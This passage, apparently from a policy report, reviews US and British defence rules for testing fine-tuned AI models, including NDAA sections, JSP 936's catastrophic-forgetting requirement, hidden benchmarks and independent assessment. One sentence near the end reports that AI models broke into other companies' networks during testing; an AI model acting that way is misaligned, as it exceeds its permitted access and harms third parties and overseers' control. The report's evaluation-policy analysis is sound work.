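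Most of the other Pentagon material is guidance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) published a generative AI toolkit in December 2024, described in its *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The toolkit takes project leaders through each stage of a product's life. It includes a guide to whether generative AI suits the task and 33 tools for risks specific to generative AI. It extends an earlier toolkit, which is a voluntary process according to CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023).

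*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) worked through how an imaginary targeting program would buy AI under the Pentagon's rules for software. The core rules do not fully cover what a tester of AI needs. The paper found explicit coverage of AI testing only after adding the CDAO's supplementary guidance, which project managers could easily overlook.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, Congress's annual defence policy law, was enacted in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), from ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to create by June 2027 a standard framework for assessing its AI models, with performance standards and test procedures. The Pentagon must then use the framework to assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. A system can count as major only if at least 500 people in the department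 use it each year.

The 500-user threshold matters for specialised models because a model built for one targeting cell or one dialect may never have that many users. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that some of the most powerful systems, with highly consequential uses, could be available to only a few people. They also criticise the long timetable and the lack of performance thresholds set by Congress, although they accept that thresholds written into law could quickly become outdated. The Pentagon could cover smaller systems in its framework, but the law does not clearly require it to.

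The same act restricts which models a developer can start from. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI systems from DeepSeek or from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, with case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. This could well rule out a fine-tuned version of a Chinese open model, such as the Qwen model behind *SALUTE*, however well it performed in tests.

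The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, replaced an earlier memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. It requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable and robust. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended conditions. On those definitions, the specialised model in the cost example has a robustness problem, but the memorandum gives no figure for an acceptable drop in performance. It allows agencies to use customised models but does not mention fine-tuning or set separate tests for it.

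The memorandum called for a policy on governing AI in national security systems by early September and for standard test methods by early October. Some of those methods may be classified, so outsiders may never see them all. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. That should give testers notice before a vendor replaces a model's weights.

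Political pressure favours fast adoption. Basumallik and colleagues contrast the act's security requirements with a Pentagon strategy memo of January 2026 that includes the phrase "speed wins". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, responded to the June memorandum by telling Breaking Defense that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe". Delay is also a risk, because a model that takes two years to approve may be worse than the general model available by then. This is a reason to prepare the test questions and graders in advance.

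The same act also requires each intelligence agency to track and evaluate the performance of the AI it buys or builds, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025). That should include specialised models. The section also encourages agencies to share models and weights that others could reuse. A model tested on one agency's reports would still need testing on the reports of any agency that reuses it.

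*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* (ETO AGORA) also requires testing standards in proportion to risk, including benchmarks for common uses such as machine translation. The intelligence community's chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test models before buying them. Neither section sets a limit on how much general ability a model may lose. Congress may add to these duties. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), reported in May, would change the agencies' AI standards and require a review of how they use AI to support targeting.

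### The British rule on forgetting

Britain has the clearest rule for fine-tuned models. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to every defence project that includes AI. When a model is updated with new training data, the project must test both its old and new behaviours. The policy says this is partly to make sure that "catastrophic forgetting" has not occurred. Reporting only a higher score on military questions would not meet this requirement.

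Several other rules in JSP 936 affect specialisation. Before an existing model is retrained, the person responsible for the risk must have enough information about its known errors and weaknesses. Projects must keep separate data for training, for the developer's own tests and for verification by another team. They must also show that the AI behaves safely on inputs outside the conditions it was designed for. A model developed with classified data must be classified at least as highly as that data, and possibly higher because it combines many records. This limits who can test the model.

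JSP 936 also deals with people. Projects must involve users in testing after a system is retrained, and user training should cover unusual cases so that people learn when to trust the system. For important or risky decisions, an expert should make additional checks on its output. ("Must" marks a compulsory requirement in JSP 936, and "should" marks recommended practice.)

The ministry lets each project choose its margins. A project may argue that the AI poses no greater risk than the system or person it replaces, which is close to the logic of a non-inferiority test. According to the cover note, the document is an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. A newer guide, the AI Practitioner's Handbook, shows how the ministry expects developers to provide evidence, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

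Civilian rules have a similar gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. There are good reasons to leave those choices to people who know the task, but doing so also lets a developer follow the rules and still choose a margin wide enough for its own model to pass.

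### Secrecy and independent assessment

An agency has to keep its test questions out of developers' training data. The 2025 contracts with the four AI companies make this harder because they allow the Pentagon to share its benchmark datasets with the companies. A company can use those datasets to learn what the military needs, but once it has them, they can no longer serve as a hidden test of its models. To keep both benefits, the agency can share one set of questions for development and reserve another for tests run by its own staff.

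Outsiders cannot find the bad questions in a hidden test, so an ambiguous question or an outdated answer key could favour one model for years. The agency could ask cleared reviewers from another agency to check a sample of the questions and answers. It could also publish the test's design, size and error bars, with a few unclassified examples, without revealing much to an adversary.

People who can grade classified answers are scarce, since they need a security clearance, expert knowledge and time away from their usual work. If two models each answer 740 questions, and two graders each spend five minutes on every answer, grading takes about 247 hours, or six weeks for one full-time person. A judge model on the classified network can grade the answers first, while people grade a random sample to correct the judge model's bias. Graders can also skip questions on which the two models gave the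 same answer in different words, because those don't affect the comparison.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks it would be a mistake to let companies do much of this work themselves, and wants independent assessment instead. She told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She considers their risk forecasts so far poorly supported by evidence and skewed towards dangers that benefit the companies, such as a supposed AI arms race. She also questioned whether the companies are fit to help build safeguards, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing.

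The contracts justify involving the companies on the grounds that the leading AI developers have advanced methods for forecasting risks and a clear view of what the next models will be able to do, so they can help the Pentagon avoid surprises. A company also knows what it used in training and can examine weights that it will not give to outsiders. OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 allows it to place engineers with military commands, where they could see failures that no benchmark covers.

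These are good reasons to have companies look for faults, but they don't answer Khlaaf's objection to letting companies judge how serious those faults are. A company that earns money from a deployment has an interest in finding the remaining risk acceptable. It may also know little about what happens after deployment. The Intercept reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

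Better independent testing requires access to the training data, the model and the training settings. *DoD Manual 5000.101* directs test organisations to help write contracts that give them this access, and the same terms would suit a specialised language model. JSP 936 requires as much confidence in AI from a supplier as in AI built by the ministry, and warns that ministry teams may need to build extra capacity where a supplier's evidence falls short. Hiring an outside assessor does not yet fully solve the problem. The interviews in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) suggest that standards for outside assessment are inconsistent and largely private, so two assessors might reach different verdicts on the same model.

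An assessor from another part of government would avoid some of the secrecy problems. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon's framework to include procedures for using other agencies' assessments, and the June memorandum proposes a test range for national security AI, if Congress funds it. Government testers can also have conflicts of interest, especially if they work for the official who championed the model. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who issued the manual, is independent of the offices that buy systems. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink to 46 government staff, about half its previous size, so it may have few people to test language models.
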